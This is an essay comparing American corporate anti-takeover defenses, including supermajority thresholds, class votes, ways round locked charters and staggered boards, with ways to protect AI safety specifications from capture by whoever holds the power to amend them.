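# Corporate anti-takeover defenses as models for protecting AI safety rules from capture

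## Who can change the rules, and why that power needs protection

Anti-takeover defenses are legal arrangements that make it hard for someone to gain control of a company against its board's wishes. American companies have used them for decades, and lawyers and economists still argue about whom they protect. They are relevant to AI because developers and researchers want to hold AI systems to written safety rules. Somebody has to have the power to amend those rules, and whoever gains that power can undo the rules without breaking any of them.

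The sale of Twitter shows how a new owner can replace a company's rules. Elon Musk's purchase closed on October 27, 2022. Twitter reported to the US securities regulator that Musk had become its sole director, that all nine previous directors had left, and that new versions of its founding document and internal rules took effect with the merger. Twitter's board had agreed to the deal. In a hostile takeover, a buyer seeks the same result against the board's wishes, and a majority of the votes is usually enough to achieve it.

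### From votes to rules

A company's shareholders ordinarily have one vote per share. They elect the directors, who form the board, and the board appoints and supervises the managers. The charter, which Delaware law calls the certificate of incorporation, is the company's founding legal document. The bylaws rank below the charter and cover meetings, elections and how the board operates.

Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* sets the default procedure for amending a charter. The board adopts a resolution that states the amendment and declares it advisable, and then the holders of a majority of the outstanding voting shares must approve it. A few minor changes, such as a new company name, need no shareholder vote. Nearly everything in the charter can be amended this way, including the company's purpose. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 242*, a teaching commentary, compares the charter to a constitution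 and points out that shareholders cannot start an amendment themselves. Bylaws are easier to change. Shareholders can always amend them, and the charter can also let the board do so without a shareholder vote.

A vote in late 1978 at PSA, the parent of Pacific Southwest Airlines, shows how much the procedure for changing rules matters. PSA asked its shareholders to approve charter amendments that would discourage takeovers. Martin Lipton's *Takeover Bids in the Target's Boardroom* (1979) reports 1,702,205 votes for and 1,148,136 against. That was 60 percent of the votes cast, but PSA needed a majority of all 3,339,498 eligible shares. The amendments received 51 percent of those, a margin of 32,455 votes. The leading opponent, who owned about a fifth of the company, asked to review the balloting. PSA refused and said it would file the new charter immediately. Management had proposed the amendments,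 and the company also controlled access to the ballots.

An outsider can buy control of a company, usually through a tender offer, which is a public offer to buy shares from every holder at a stated price above the market price. As Econlib explains, the bidder needs enough shares to vote in a new board, which can then replace the managers. The alternative is a proxy fight, in which a challenger asks the other shareholders to elect its board candidates. This costs less because the challenger doesn't have to buy their shares.

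Both routes depend on the board. A buyer with 51 percent of the votes cannot amend the charter if the board is opposed, because only the board can propose an amendment. Once the buyer's own candidates control the board, the buyer controls both the proposal and the approval. Many anti-takeover defenses make it slower or more expensive to turn votes into board seats, while others raise the share of votes needed to pass an amendment.

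### What a safety specification is

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of methods for giving an AI system a quantitative guarantee of safety. They argue that testing alone cannot supply one, because testers can miss serious failures. Their framework has a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which describes the effects that are acceptable; and a verifier, which checks the system against the specification and produces a proof or a bound on the risk. In symbols, the verifier certifies that

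P(*A* violates *S*, according to *W*) ≤ δ

where *A* is the AI system, *S* the specification, *W* the world model and δ the level of risk that society will accept. A full formal proof brings the bound down to zero, though still only relative to *W*.

One example is an AI system that screens requests for synthetic DNA. The world model relates molecular structures to disease. The specification requires the system to reject sequences that someone could use to make pathogens or toxic chemicals, and accept sequences useful for health. For each sequence, the system must verify that the risk of harmful use is below a conservative bound.

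Suppose someone with the authority to amend *S* removes one family of viruses from the forbidden products, or raises δ from one in a million to one in a thousand. The verifier works as before, but it will issue valid certificates for sequences it would have blocked the previous day. The change may be hard to notice. If the new specification permits everything the old one did and more, every existing proof still holds, so no system already in use fails a check. Editing the world model, for instance to class a toxin as harmless, can have the same effect without changing the specification. Safeguards on amendments must therefore cover both the world model and the specification.

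The framework can account for honest error. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a specification proved over *n* steps will hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, that is about 90 percent. Developers who are unsure what the right rule is can also verify a system against several specifications, or against a probability distribution over them. None of these methods covers a deliberate change to the specification by someone entitled to make it. Dalrymple and colleagues write that collective deliberation should ideally settle the risk criteria, and that outsiders and regulators can audit a concrete specification, but they offer no procedure for amending one.

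Somebody has to be able to amend the specification, even though freezing it would be simpler, because the first version is unlikely to be right. People don't agree on exactly what counts as "harm". Developers can substitute something easier to measure, but a substitute that matches people's judgement well in normal cases may stop matching it once a capable system optimises for it. The framework also allows deployment for a limited period, after which the system must pass verification again or shut down. Each renewal would presumably apply the specification then in force, so an amendment would reach old systems as well as new ones.

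The specification matters more as proofs become easier to produce. Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, writes that as verification scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme originally aimed to build consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verified "gatekeepers". Ammann now thinks timely international consensus is less likely, and says it is an open problem which institutions could keep the technology accountable and open to challenge. Without an international body in charge, individual developers will probably control many of the specifications, and an ordinary change of corporate control can then give new people power over them.

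### Capture from outside and from inside

Capture means gaining control of the process for amending a rule and using it for ends the rule was meant to prevent. With an AI specification, an outside company might do this by buying the developer, or an outside group might win a majority on the body that approves amendments. The developer itself is the incumbent, and it may have a product ready that the current specification blocks. It may not need anyone's vote to loosen the rule.

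Corporate law has long dealt with incumbents who rewrite rules to stay in place. In *Kellner v. AIM ImmunoTech*, decided on July 11, 2024, the Delaware Supreme Court considered advance notice bylaws, which set out what shareholders must disclose, and by when, to nominate directors. The board of AIM, a small drug company, had tightened its bylaws while a shareholder, Ted Kellner, was trying to nominate rival candidates. Bookout, Larkin and colleagues (2024) write in *Delaware Supreme Court Clarifies Standards Applicable To Advance Notice Bylaws* that the new bylaws followed a change to the proxy rules. According to Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Clarifies Tests for Advance Notice Bylaw Challenges*, the trial court thought four of the provisions seemed designed to thwart a proxy contest and "entrench the directors".

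The Supreme Court agreed about the motive. It held that the board had breached its duty of loyalty and that the amended bylaws were unenforceable, according to Linklaters' *Delaware Supreme Court on Advance Notice Bylaws and Proxy Contests*. Kellner still lost his nominations because he and his nominees had been dishonest in their notice to the company. A general preference for challengers or for boards would have rewarded one side, so ruling against both took a court independent of Kellner and AIM.

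In this field, the trial court's word "entrenchment" has a settled meaning, the protection of incumbents from removal even when they perform badly or serve themselves. The same clause can defend against outsiders and entrench incumbents. A bylaw that requires challengers to make early and full disclosure may help shareholders cast informed votes, or it may prevent them from ever getting a choice.

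### The dispute over takeovers

Whether boards should have such defenses depends partly on what one thinks takeovers are for. Henry Manne, in *Mergers and the market for corporate control*, first published in 1965 and reprinted in 2009, treated control of a company as a valuable asset that people buy and sell. He assumed that a company's share price closely follows the efficiency of its management. On this view, when managers do badly, the price falls and the company becomes cheap to buy. A bidder can then take control, install better managers and profit from the recovery. The possibility of such a takeover protects small shareholders, who have little hope of disciplining managers themselves.

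Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1981 that the board of a company facing a takeover bid should take no defensive action and let the shareholders decide. If boards can defeat bids, they reasoned, fewer bidders will spend money looking for badly run companies, and managers will have less reason to fear a takeover, even at companies that never receive a bid.

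Lipton, a New York lawyer, had argued the opposite two years before Easterbrook and Fischel. The SEC Historical Society describes him as the strongest advocate of directors' discretion. He held that responding to a takeover bid is a business decision like other large ones, and that directors who act in good faith and on a reasonable basis should be free to refuse. He argued that if directors had to accept any bid well above the market price, they would also have to ask every year whether the company could be sold or liquidated at a premium. He thought no company could plan for the long term under such a duty, and that its employees and suppliers could not rely on it to stay in business.

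Lipton's evidence is weaker than his logic, and shows at best that refusing an offer is sometimes right. He looked at 36 hostile tender offers that targets had defeated between the end of 1973 and June 1979. In more than half of them, the shares later traded above the rejected offer or another buyer paid more. Dictaphone turned down $12 a share in 1974 and sold for $28 in 1979. But Marshall Field rejected $42 in 1978, and its shares were at $17.87 in August 1979. Lipton did not adjust the figures for dividends or for the value of money over time, so a share that took five years to pass the offer price counts as a success even if the holder could have earned more by selling and investing the money elsewhere.

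Lipton also pointed out that the market had recently priced most companies at half to two-thirds of what they were worth to someone acquiring control. He took this to mean that even a generous-looking bid could be too low. A follower of Manne could take the same gap as a measure of how much better the company might do under someone else, and the figure is consistent with both views.

The argument of his that has lasted best, in my reading of the dispute's logic, concerns the choice shareholders face.

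Shareholders can feel pressure to accept a tender offer they think is too low, because each has to decide alone. Suppose a holder believes her shares are worth $50, and a bidder offers $40 on condition that a majority sells. If enough others sell and she doesn't, she is left with a minority stake that is hard to trade, and the new owner will probably force her out later at the same $40. If too few sell, the bid lapses and she keeps her shares whatever she chose. Selling therefore protects her if the bid succeeds and makes no difference if it fails, so a majority may sell at $40 even though most of them would rather have refused. Lipton concluded that only the board can make an uncoerced decision to reject. He acknowledged exceptions, such as Unitek, whose holders mostly declined $30 a share from Airco in 1976. Bristol-Myers paid $59.14 little more than a year later.

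The coercion problem shows that shareholders need a way to decide together, but this doesn't require directors to decide for them. A separate vote on the bid would let shareholders refuse it without fear of being left with minority shares if it succeeds. British rules give shareholders some of this power. According to the Cato Institute (2007), British managers may not take "frustrating action" against a bid without shareholder consent, while a strong combination of defenses leaves American managers with almost complete discretion.

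Takeovers also affect people who own no shares. Lipton cites *Herald Co. v. Seawell*, a 1972 case in which a federal appeals court held that a newspaper's directors had obligations to employees and the public, and could resist a takeover that they believed would damage the paper's character and quality. The keepers of a safety rule would want to make a similar claim. A self-interested board could also use it as an excuse, because nobody can check "character and quality" against a share price. But the share price is an imperfect measure of what a takeover achieved, since a rise may partly be money taken from employees or suppliers. *Why Do Corporations Merge and Why Should Law Care?*, a later review of the merger evidence, goes further and finds that the market for corporate control yields "no meaningful benefits at all". If that is right, removing defenses would discipline managers less than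 Manne hoped, though the finding would not make entrenched managers any better.

### The question for AI safety rules

Can a company or an AI developer make a rule hard to capture without making its keepers impossible to remove? The difficulty of changing a rule's text is separate from the difficulty of replacing its keepers. Corporate defenses often make the text harder to change by making the keepers harder to replace, which is how keepers become entrenched.

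Making the text itself hard to amend also makes it hard to update. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, equates "hard-to-amend" with "hard-to-weaken", but it also calls for a conference every three years, perhaps more often, because AI changes so quickly. It reserves the slow amendment procedure for the treaty's purposes and governing structure and lets technical categories and restrictions change faster. Companies make a similar division between charter and bylaws, and the AIM case is a warning that a board acting alone can do a good deal of damage through the bylaws, which are easier to change.

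Manne's argument also depends on share prices, because shareholders who see a price fall can suspect the managers. An AI safety specification has no market price, and a weakened one may still yield valid proofs for years before anyone is hurt. Outsiders would need another way to find out that its keepers were failing, and a way to remove them.

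## Supermajority votes and class vetoes over charter amendments

The most direct way to protect a rule is to require more votes to change it. A supermajority rule raises the threshold above a simple majority, often to two-thirds or more, and a class vote gives the holders of one class of shares a veto. The strength of either protection depends on how many people vote and whether a determined majority can reach the same result by another legal route.

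### The steps of an amendment

Under section 242 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, a board that proposes a charter amendment can reserve the right to drop it even after shareholders have approved it. The board reserves this right in its resolution and can use it only until the company's filing with the state takes effect.

Because approval takes a majority of all outstanding shares, as it did at PSA, not voting has the same effect as voting no. Delaware makes an exception for some changes to the number of authorised shares. A company listed on a stock exchange can generally make those changes if more votes are cast for them than against.

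Section 109 sets the easier procedure for bylaws, which shareholders can amend without the board. The Delaware Code lets a charter contain anything that could go in the bylaws, so drafters can choose where to put a rule, though a bylaw may not contradict the charter. Putting a rule in the charter gives the board a veto over changing it. It also stops the board from changing the rule alone, which matters most when the rule constrains the board. AIM's directors could rewrite the nomination rules in the middle of a contest because those rules were in the bylaws.

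If a charter amendment would harm the powers, preferences or special rights of one class of shares, a majority of that class must approve it in a separate vote, even if those shares ordinarily carry no vote. If the class makes up 5 percent of a company's shares, holders of 2.5 percent of the company's shares can therefore block the amendment, however the other shareholders vote.

An amendment that harms a class of shareholders triggers a separate class vote only if it harms a right particular to that class. Fox Corporation has Class B shares that vote and Class A shares that mostly don't. In 2022 its board proposed to shield the company's officers from paying damages for careless decisions. Class A holders argued that they should have a separate vote because the change took away their right to sue. The Delaware courts disagreed in *In re Fox Corporation/Snap* (2024), because the right to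 sue came with owning any stock, not Class A stock in particular. Companies also misjudge which shares count as a separate class. Troutman (2023) describes a ruling against a listed shell company that had raised money to buy a private business. The court held that its Class A and Class B shares were separate classes, so two of its charter proposals needed a separate Class A vote.

A charter can also require a larger vote of shareholders or directors than the law does, for any corporate action. Under Section 242(b)(4), only the same larger vote can alter or repeal such a clause. Otherwise a bare majority could delete the clause at one meeting and pass the forbidden change at the next. Delaware does not require the larger vote to adopt the clause, so holders of 51 percent of the shares can vote a two-thirds clause into the charter but cannot remove it on their own if they regret it a year later.

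### How small a block can stop a change

Let *q* be the share of all outstanding shares that must approve an amendment, *t* the turnout (the share of all outstanding shares that vote for or against) and *b* the share that vote against. The votes in favour then come to *t* − *b*, so the amendment passes only if

*t* − *b* ≥ *q*

and an opposing block wins whenever *b* is greater than *t* − *q*, that is, whenever it exceeds turnout minus threshold. Supporters need a fraction *q*/*t* of the votes cast.

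Suppose a charter amendment needs approval from two-thirds of all shares, but holders of only 80 percent of shares vote. Supporters then need 83.3 percent of the votes cast (66.7/80), or five votes for every vote against instead of two. A block holding just over 13.3 percent of all shares can therefore stop the amendment.

| Threshold (of all shares) | Turnout | Votes cast needed | Opposing block that wins (of all shares) |
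|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 80% | More than 62.5% | 30% |
| 66.7% | 90% | 74.1% | More than 23.3% |
| 66.7% | 80% | 83.3% | More than 13.3% |
| 80% | 85% | 94.1% | More than 5% |
| 80% | 80% | 100% | Any opposition at all |
| 80% | 75% | Cannot pass | None needed |

For each percentage point that turnout falls, the stake needed to block an amendment also falls by a point. Anyone who wants to keep a rule can therefore try to lower turnout as well as persuade voters, and not encouraging people to vote may be enough.

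The holder of a blocking stake may not support the rule's purpose. In the two-thirds example, an investor with 14 percent of the company can stop others from weakening a good rule or from strengthening a weak one. A high threshold makes it harder to capture the power to change rules, but it also makes the power to block changes cheaper to buy. A 14 percent stake costs much less than control.

### Amendments that failed with overwhelming support

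Shareholders of Phillips 66, an American oil refiner, once voted on a charter amendment that the board fully supported. It failed even though more than 98 percent of the votes cast were in favour, because the charter required the approval of 80 percent of all outstanding shares. Turnout must therefore have been below 82 percent. As Hirst explains in *Frozen Charters*, many people hold shares through a broker and never tell the broker how to vote them. Such shares made up 16 percent of the total at Phillips 66.

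Before 2012, brokers could vote these shares on charter amendments, and they tended to follow management's recommendation. The New York Stock Exchange then ended the practice, reasoning that brokers have no economic stake in the outcome. Over the next three years, 63 charter amendments failed despite winning at least 90 percent of the votes cast. Hirst calculates that 54 of them would have passed under the old practice, assuming everyone else had voted the same way. He also estimates that between 13 and 15 percent of American companies had lost the ability to amend part of their charters. Hirst wasn't neutral, since he had helped run a project whose clients pressed for many of these amendments, including the one at Phillips 66, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on his views. The exchange's decision lowered turnout, which made 80 percent clauses much stricter than they had been when companies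 adopted them, even though the charters hadn't changed.

Hirst's preferred remedies include having brokers vote uninstructed shares in the same proportions as other shareholders vote theirs. This would take absent holders out of the count without giving their votes to management.

The drugmaker Eli Lilly has been trying to escape an 80 percent rule for longer. Its board introduced the rule decades ago to discourage unwanted takeovers, according to IBJ's *In ninth try, Eli Lilly asks shareholders to end staggered terms*. The rule protects a staggered board, in which only about a third of the directors face election each year. It also applies to removing directors early, and to mergers with anyone who has acquired 5 percent of the company, unless directors unconnected to that shareholder have approved the deal beforehand. Removing the rule takes 80 percent as well. (Lilly is an Indiana company,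 so this last lock comes from its own articles and not from section 242.)

Eli Lilly's board asked shareholders to repeal the supermajority requirements every year from 2010 to 2012 and from 2018 to 2025, and lost each time. For the twelfth attempt, on May 4, 2026, Eli Lilly's *Form 8-K* (2026) reports 664.5 million shares for repeal and 98.6 million against, out of 944.8 million outstanding. Repeal won 87.1 percent of the votes for and against, but only 70.3 percent of all shares, short of the 80 percent required. Turnout on the question was 80.8 percent, so opposition from 0.8 percent of the company's shares would have been enough to defeat it.

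Uninstructed shares do not fully explain this defeat. Brokers held 82.5 million shares that they could not vote on the question, but even with all of them in favour, repeal would have reached only 79.1 percent and failed. The largest shareholder is the Lilly Endowment, a charitable foundation with 92.2 million shares, or 9.8 percent. The shareholder activist John Chevedden asserts, in a proposal published by the investor coalition ICCR (2026), that the Endowment opposes annual elections for all directors and has enough votes to prevent them. Lilly publishes only totals, so outsiders cannot confirm how the Endowment voted, but the totals closely fit Chevedden's account. If the Endowment voted against repeal, it could have carried the proposal by switching sides, with about 800,000 votes to spare.

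One can read the Lilly case as a success for the supermajority rule, which was meant to prevent a sale of the company without very broad agreement. Lilly's board concedes that such requirements make it harder for a few large holders to force through a takeover. But the merger clause exempts the Endowment, so the rule does not restrain every large holder equally. A sceptic might also doubt how hard the directors are trying to repeal it, since a board risks little by proposing a repeal it expects to lose. Chevedden wanted Lilly to report what it spends on gathering votes for the proposal, which would be one way to find out. Even if the directors are sincere, they and the holders of 70 percent of the shares cannot remove a clause that an earlier board introduced.

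### Ways round a locked charter

A threshold protects a rule only against the procedures it covers. The Delaware Supreme Court established this in two cases about dividends owed to preferred shareholders, who have a right to be paid before ordinary shareholders. In 1936 it struck down a charter amendment that cancelled such dividends, but in 1940 it let another company cancel them through a merger.

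In *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk, Inc*, a ruling of Delaware's Court of Chancery, Fioravanti (2024) uses the pair to illustrate the doctrine of independent legal significance. Under this doctrine, a company that meets the conditions of one procedure in the statute does not have to meet those of another, even if both produce the same result.

A company can replace its charter by merging into another company, often a shell it already owns, that has a different charter. By default, the merger needs approval from a majority of the outstanding shares. In *Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft* (1989), preferred shareholders had a class vote on charter changes that would harm them. Warner planned a merger that would exchange their shares for a different kind of preferred stock. The court held that they had no class vote on the merger because the protection covered only amendments under section 242.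 Lawyers for another company had tried broader wording that referred to changes made "by amendment" to the charter "or otherwise", but in 1992 the Court of Chancery held that this was still too vague to cover a merger.

The outcome was different in the Delaware Supreme Court's *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp* (1998). Avatex wanted a merger that would turn its preferred shares into common stock and eliminate the charter that protected them. This charter gave the preferred holders a vote on harmful changes "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise", and the court held that those words entitled them to vote on the merger. It told future drafters to use the same phrase. UPS's old charter lacked it. When the company reorganised under a new parent in 1999, the Court of Chancery held that a supermajority clause did not apply, even though the reorganisation in effect gave UPS a new charter.

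A company can also get around a supermajority requirement by reincorporating in another state. The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, required two-thirds of the voting power to amend certain articles of its charter. In 2024 its board proposed converting the company into a Nevada corporation with a charter inconsistent with some of those articles. Jeff Green, the chief executive, controlled about 49 percent of the votes, largely through high-vote shares. He needed about 2 percent of the remaining votes if a majority was enough to approve the conversion, and about 35 percent if two-thirds was required.

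Fioravanti held that a majority was enough because the clause covered amending or repealing the Delaware charter, and the conversion took place under a different section of the law. The shareholder who sued had asked the court to look at the substance of the move. That objection has force, since most people reading the clause would think it protected those articles. Fioravanti answered that companies and investors need predictable rules, and that drafters had known since Avatex which words to use. Another clause in the same charter mentioned mergers and similar transactions, which suggested that its drafters could have included them here.

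The Trade Desk ruling was about counting votes, but shareholders can also argue that a move is unfair, for instance because it makes a controlling shareholder harder to sue. Shareholders of TripAdvisor and its controlling company made that argument after the two boards approved moves to Nevada in 2023. The Court of Chancery was prepared to apply entire fairness, a demanding test that requires the people who made a decision to show that both the process and the result were fair. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed in *Maffei v. Palkon*, decided on February 4, 2025. JD Supra's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Chancery Court and Applies Business Judgment Review* reports that the court applied the business judgment rule, under which courts normally defer to directors, and kept entire fairness for cases where a controller receives a material benefit that other shareholders do not share. The court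 found a future reduction in lawsuits too speculative to count as such a benefit, so a controller who can win the vote now has less reason to worry about a legal challenge.

The third way around these protections is for the legislature to change the law, which requires no action by the company. Delaware treats its corporation statute, including later amendments, as part of every company's charter. From 1999 to 2022, a Delaware company could convert into an out-of-state one only if every share approved, including non-voting shares. The legislature then reduced the requirement to a majority. Where existing charters restricted mergers, it extended those restrictions to conversions, but The Trade Desk's two-thirds clause restricted amendments, so it was not covered. The old rule had not fully protected the company's shareholders, since even the plaintiff conceded that the company could have moved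 by merger with a simple majority.

In 2020, Delaware's legislature removed a more important protection for public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public benefit named in the charter. Giving up that status had required the approval of two-thirds of the outstanding shares, but now requires only the ordinary majority. Companies that had written the two-thirds requirement into their charters kept it, because section 242(b)(4) protects such clauses, while those that had relied on the statute lost it without any vote of their own.

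Legislators can also change the effect of a charter's existing wording. In *Salama v. Simon* (2024), a Delaware case, a company's charter allowed an increase in authorised shares if holders of a majority of all outstanding voting power approved. The company counted only votes cast, relying on the newer exception for listed companies, and a shareholder objected. Since August 1, 2026, the Delaware Code has provided that a common form of this clause does not preserve the outstanding-majority requirement unless it expressly rejects the votes-cast standard or requires a stricter vote than an outstanding majority.

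A protected rule is only as hard to change as the easiest lawful route to the same result. Careful drafters name mergers, consolidations and conversions in the clause that protects the rule, and write into the charter any voting threshold they would otherwise take from the statute, but they can do little to stop a future legislature from changing the law. An AI safety specification could have a similar gap. A developer that needs a supermajority to amend the specification might instead retire it and adopt a new one by ordinary vote, unless the supermajority requirement also covers replacement.

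### How high a threshold should be

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the classic answer in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagined a person choosing a voting rule for a group before knowing which proposals will come up. If *k* of the group's *n* members must agree, this person faces two kinds of cost. External costs, *E*(*k*), are the harms she expects from decisions that others make against her wishes. These fall as *k* rises and reach zero at unanimity, when she can veto anything. Decision costs, *D*(*k*), are the time and effort of getting agreement. These rise with *k*, and rise steeply near unanimity, because each remaining holdout can demand a price for consenting. The best rule minimises

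*E*(*k*) + *D*(*k*)

which happens roughly where one more required consent would add as much to the cost of deciding as it takes off the expected harm. Nothing in this reasoning makes half the votes a natural stopping point. Decisions that could do grave harm deserve a higher threshold, and routine ones a lower threshold.

The Lilly vote illustrates how fast decision costs can grow. At 80.8 percent turnout, holders of 7.2 million shares, less than 1 percent of the company, could have blocked repeal. Under a simple majority rule, blocking it at the same turnout would have taken about 31 percent of the company's shares. When absent voters count as opponents, a threshold well short of unanimity can require nearly everyone who votes to agree, so anyone using Buchanan and Tullock's method should apply it to the votes actually cast.

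The political theorists Brian Barry and Douglas Rae later objected that the method underrates the harm of leaving things as they are. If a factory pollutes a town and its owner can veto any new rule, the townspeople suffer from other people's choices just as they would if a majority had voted for the pollution. Under unanimity, external costs are zero only for someone who is content with the starting point. This is a serious problem for safety rules, because the first version may omit a hazard that nobody knew about, and a high threshold will then delay the repair. High thresholds can still be justified, but the objection suggests that the case for them is stronger for changes that loosen a rule than for changes that tighten it.

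In *Choosing How to Choose* (2004), Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson studied whether a voting rule would survive a vote on itself. In their model, each voter has some probability of favouring change over the status quo, and those who expect to want change more often prefer lower thresholds. A rule is self-stable if no alternative could win enough votes under the existing rule to replace it. They also consider constitutions with two thresholds, one for ordinary decisions and another for changing the first threshold. Raising the second can only make the first more stable, because changing the first then takes more votes. Delaware's section 242(b)(4) sets the two thresholds equal for a supermajority clause, so the self-stability test applies to it.

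Suppose a nine-member committee can amend a safety rule by simple majority, which takes five votes. Five members want to raise the threshold to seven, and four want to keep it at five. The five can vote to raise it, so the original rule is not self-stable. The seven-vote rule is self-stable, because returning to five would take seven votes and only four members want that. If two of the five later change their minds, six of the nine members will want the old threshold back, but they will still be one vote short of restoring it.

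## Staggered boards: protection by delay

A staggered board protects incumbents by slowing the election of directors, without changing how many votes a challenger needs. All of a company's directors stand for election each year by default in every American state, so a challenger with majority support can replace the whole board at one meeting. A staggered board divides the directors into classes, usually three, and only one class stands each year. Delaware has allowed this since 1899.

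### Two elections instead of one

On a board of nine with three seats up for election each year, a challenger who wins every contest holds three seats after the first annual meeting and six after the second. Control takes five seats, so the incumbents keep a six to three majority for a year after their first defeat. Gaining control takes about one year if the challenger appears just before an annual meeting and about two if the challenger appears just after it.

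*The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* (Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian, 2002) compares this wait with the wait under other arrangements, assuming a challenger who never loses a vote and is equally likely to appear at any time of year. The last two arrangements in the table are hypothetical because Delaware requires an election every year.

| Arrangement | Shortest wait | Longest wait | Average wait |
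|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders can replace the whole board at any time | None | None | None |
| Whole board elected every year | None | 1 year | 6 months |
| Staggered board with three classes | 1 year | 2 years | 18 months |
| Whole board elected every two years | None | 2 years | 1 year |
| Whole board elected every three years | None | 3 years | 18 months |

A staggered board makes a bidder wait as long, on average, as a board whose members are all elected together every three years, but it is the stronger defense because the wait is always at least a year. When all the seats are up for election together, a bidder who arrives just before the vote can win control immediately. A bidder that needs a factory or a product now will probably buy a different company rather than wait a year.

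Having to win two elections also makes it harder for a bidder to commit to a price. Shareholders are reluctant to vote for a bidder's candidates without such a commitment, and against a staggered board it has to last until the second election. Bebchuk and colleagues give the example of a company that is worth $100 a share today and will be worth either $130 or $70 in a year, with equal probability. The bidder would run it better, so it is always worth 20 percent more to the bidder. Suppose the bidder offers $110 and holds the offer open for the year. If the company does well, shareholders keep their $130 shares. If it does badly, they sell, and the bidder pays $110 for shares worth only $84 to it. The bidder therefore gets the company only at a loss of $26 a share. An offer of $130 would also lose money on average, because the company's average value to the bidder is $120. With a single election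 at the end of the year, the bidder could wait to see how the company had done and then offer a price that suited both sides.

The delay from a staggered board would matter little if the bidder could buy a majority of the shares first, since directors rarely hold out against a majority owner. Lawyers considered the staggered board a mild defense until companies combined it with the poison pill, which makes buying shares beyond a set level prohibitively expensive.

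### How a challenger can break the stagger

Bebchuk and colleagues call a staggered board "effective" only if shareholders cannot get around it, and they list three ways to do so. One is to remove directors without cause, that is, without showing misconduct. If shareholders can do this, a majority that elects three new directors to a nine-member board can also dismiss the other six. Delaware law denies shareholders this power by default when a board is staggered, but a company's charter can restore it.

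Shareholders may also be able to enlarge the board and fill the new seats. If they add four seats to the original nine, a challenger who wins those and the three seats already up for election holds seven of the thirteen. If the stagger appears only in the bylaws, a majority of shareholders can usually repeal it and put every seat up for election.

A high voting threshold can close these gaps, as it did at Circon, a medical device company. In August 1996 U.S. Surgical offered $18 a share for Circon, almost 70 percent above the market price. Circon's bylaws let the board set its own size, and shareholders could change that only with the votes of two-thirds of all outstanding shares. Directors and employees held about a quarter of the shares, so U.S. Surgical would have needed 89 percent of the rest, but 10 to 15 percent of shares typically go unvoted in such contests.

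Surgical chose to go through two elections instead. It won two seats in October 1997, more than a year after its offer. Before the next election, Surgical was bought by Tyco, which had a policy against hostile acquisitions, so the bid ended. One Circon director had advised the chief executive to "wait it out" because something would happen, and he was right. But Circon's sales stayed flat during the 26-month contest, and it couldn't keep its sales force together even with extra pay. In September 1998 Circon sold itself to another buyer for 17 percent less than Surgical had first offered.

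### Moving the meeting: the Airgas ruling

Air Products tried to shorten the wait by changing the date of an election. In February 2010 it made a hostile offer of $60 a share for Airgas, a rival supplier of industrial gases, and by September it had raised the offer to $65.50. Airgas had nine directors in three classes. Its charter required 67 percent of the total voting power to change the directors' staggered terms or to remove a director without cause.

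At Airgas's annual meeting on September 15, 2010, shareholders elected Air Products' three candidates. They also passed Air Products' proposed bylaw, which set the next annual meeting for January 18, 2011. Airgas had never held one earlier in the year than July 28. The bylaw would have put three more seats up for election after four months instead of about twelve, and winning them would have given Air Products' candidates a majority of the board. It received 51.8 percent of the votes cast, but only 45.8 percent of the shares entitled to vote.

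Under the charter, a director's term ended at the annual meeting "held in the third year following the year of their election". Delaware's Court of Chancery read this literally and upheld the bylaw in October, so the terms of directors elected in 2008 could end at an annual meeting in January 2011. Six weeks later the Delaware Supreme Court reversed. Ridgely (2010), writing for the court in *Airgas, Inc. v. Air Products & Chemicals, Inc.*, agreed that the wording was ambiguous but found that companies understood it to mean three-year terms. Of 58 large Delaware companies with similar wording, 46 had told shareholders that their directors served for three years. Air Products had said the same about its own board.

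The Supreme Court held that cutting eight months from the directors' terms amounted to removing them without the required 67 percent vote. It ruled that four months after the last meeting was too soon for the next one, but did not say how early a meeting may be held.

The lower court had a fair argument, since Delaware judges usually resolve unclear wording in favour of shareholders' voting rights, and Airgas could have written "three-year terms" if it meant them. The Supreme Court was also more willing to consider the substance of a manoeuvre here than the Court of Chancery was fourteen years later in the case of The Trade Desk's move to Nevada. Drafters who want a delay to hold should state its length, because otherwise whoever sets the calendar may be able to shorten it.

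### What happens when a bid arrives

Bebchuk and colleagues tested their theory on 92 hostile bids for American companies between 1996 and 2000. They read each target's charter and bylaws to see whether a challenger could get around a staggered board, and found 45 targets with effective staggered boards. Of the other 47, 11 had a staggered board that a challenger could get around.

No bidder took control of an effective staggered board by winning elections. Nine months after the bid, 60 percent of targets with an effective staggered board were still independent, compared with 34 percent of other targets. After thirty months, the figures were 47 and 23 percent. The nine-month gap was almost unchanged after adjusting for deal size, bid type and the target's other defenses. The study also looked at five contests, some outside the sample, in which a bidder had won the first of the two elections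 it needed. Only one bidder, Weyerhaeuser, acquired its target, and it did so by negotiation.

If delay strengthens a board's bargaining position, companies with effective staggered boards should sell for more. In completed takeovers by hostile bidders, the average premium over the earlier market price was 54.4 percent with an effective staggered board and 49.6 percent without one, but the sample was so small that this difference could easily be chance. Shareholders earned 18 percent over nine months when their company stayed independent and 55 percent when it was sold. After weighing the chance of each outcome, Bebchuk and colleagues estimated that an effective staggered board lowered target shareholders' returns by 8 to 10 percentage points.

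The evidence that staggered boards stop bids is stronger than the evidence that stopping them lowers shareholders' returns. A company may stay independent because bad news drove the bidder away, and its poor returns would then reflect the news as well as the lost sale. The study also covers companies only once they receive a bid, so it leaves out bids that staggered boards deterred and cannot show whether secure managers run a company better or worse before anyone tries to buy it.

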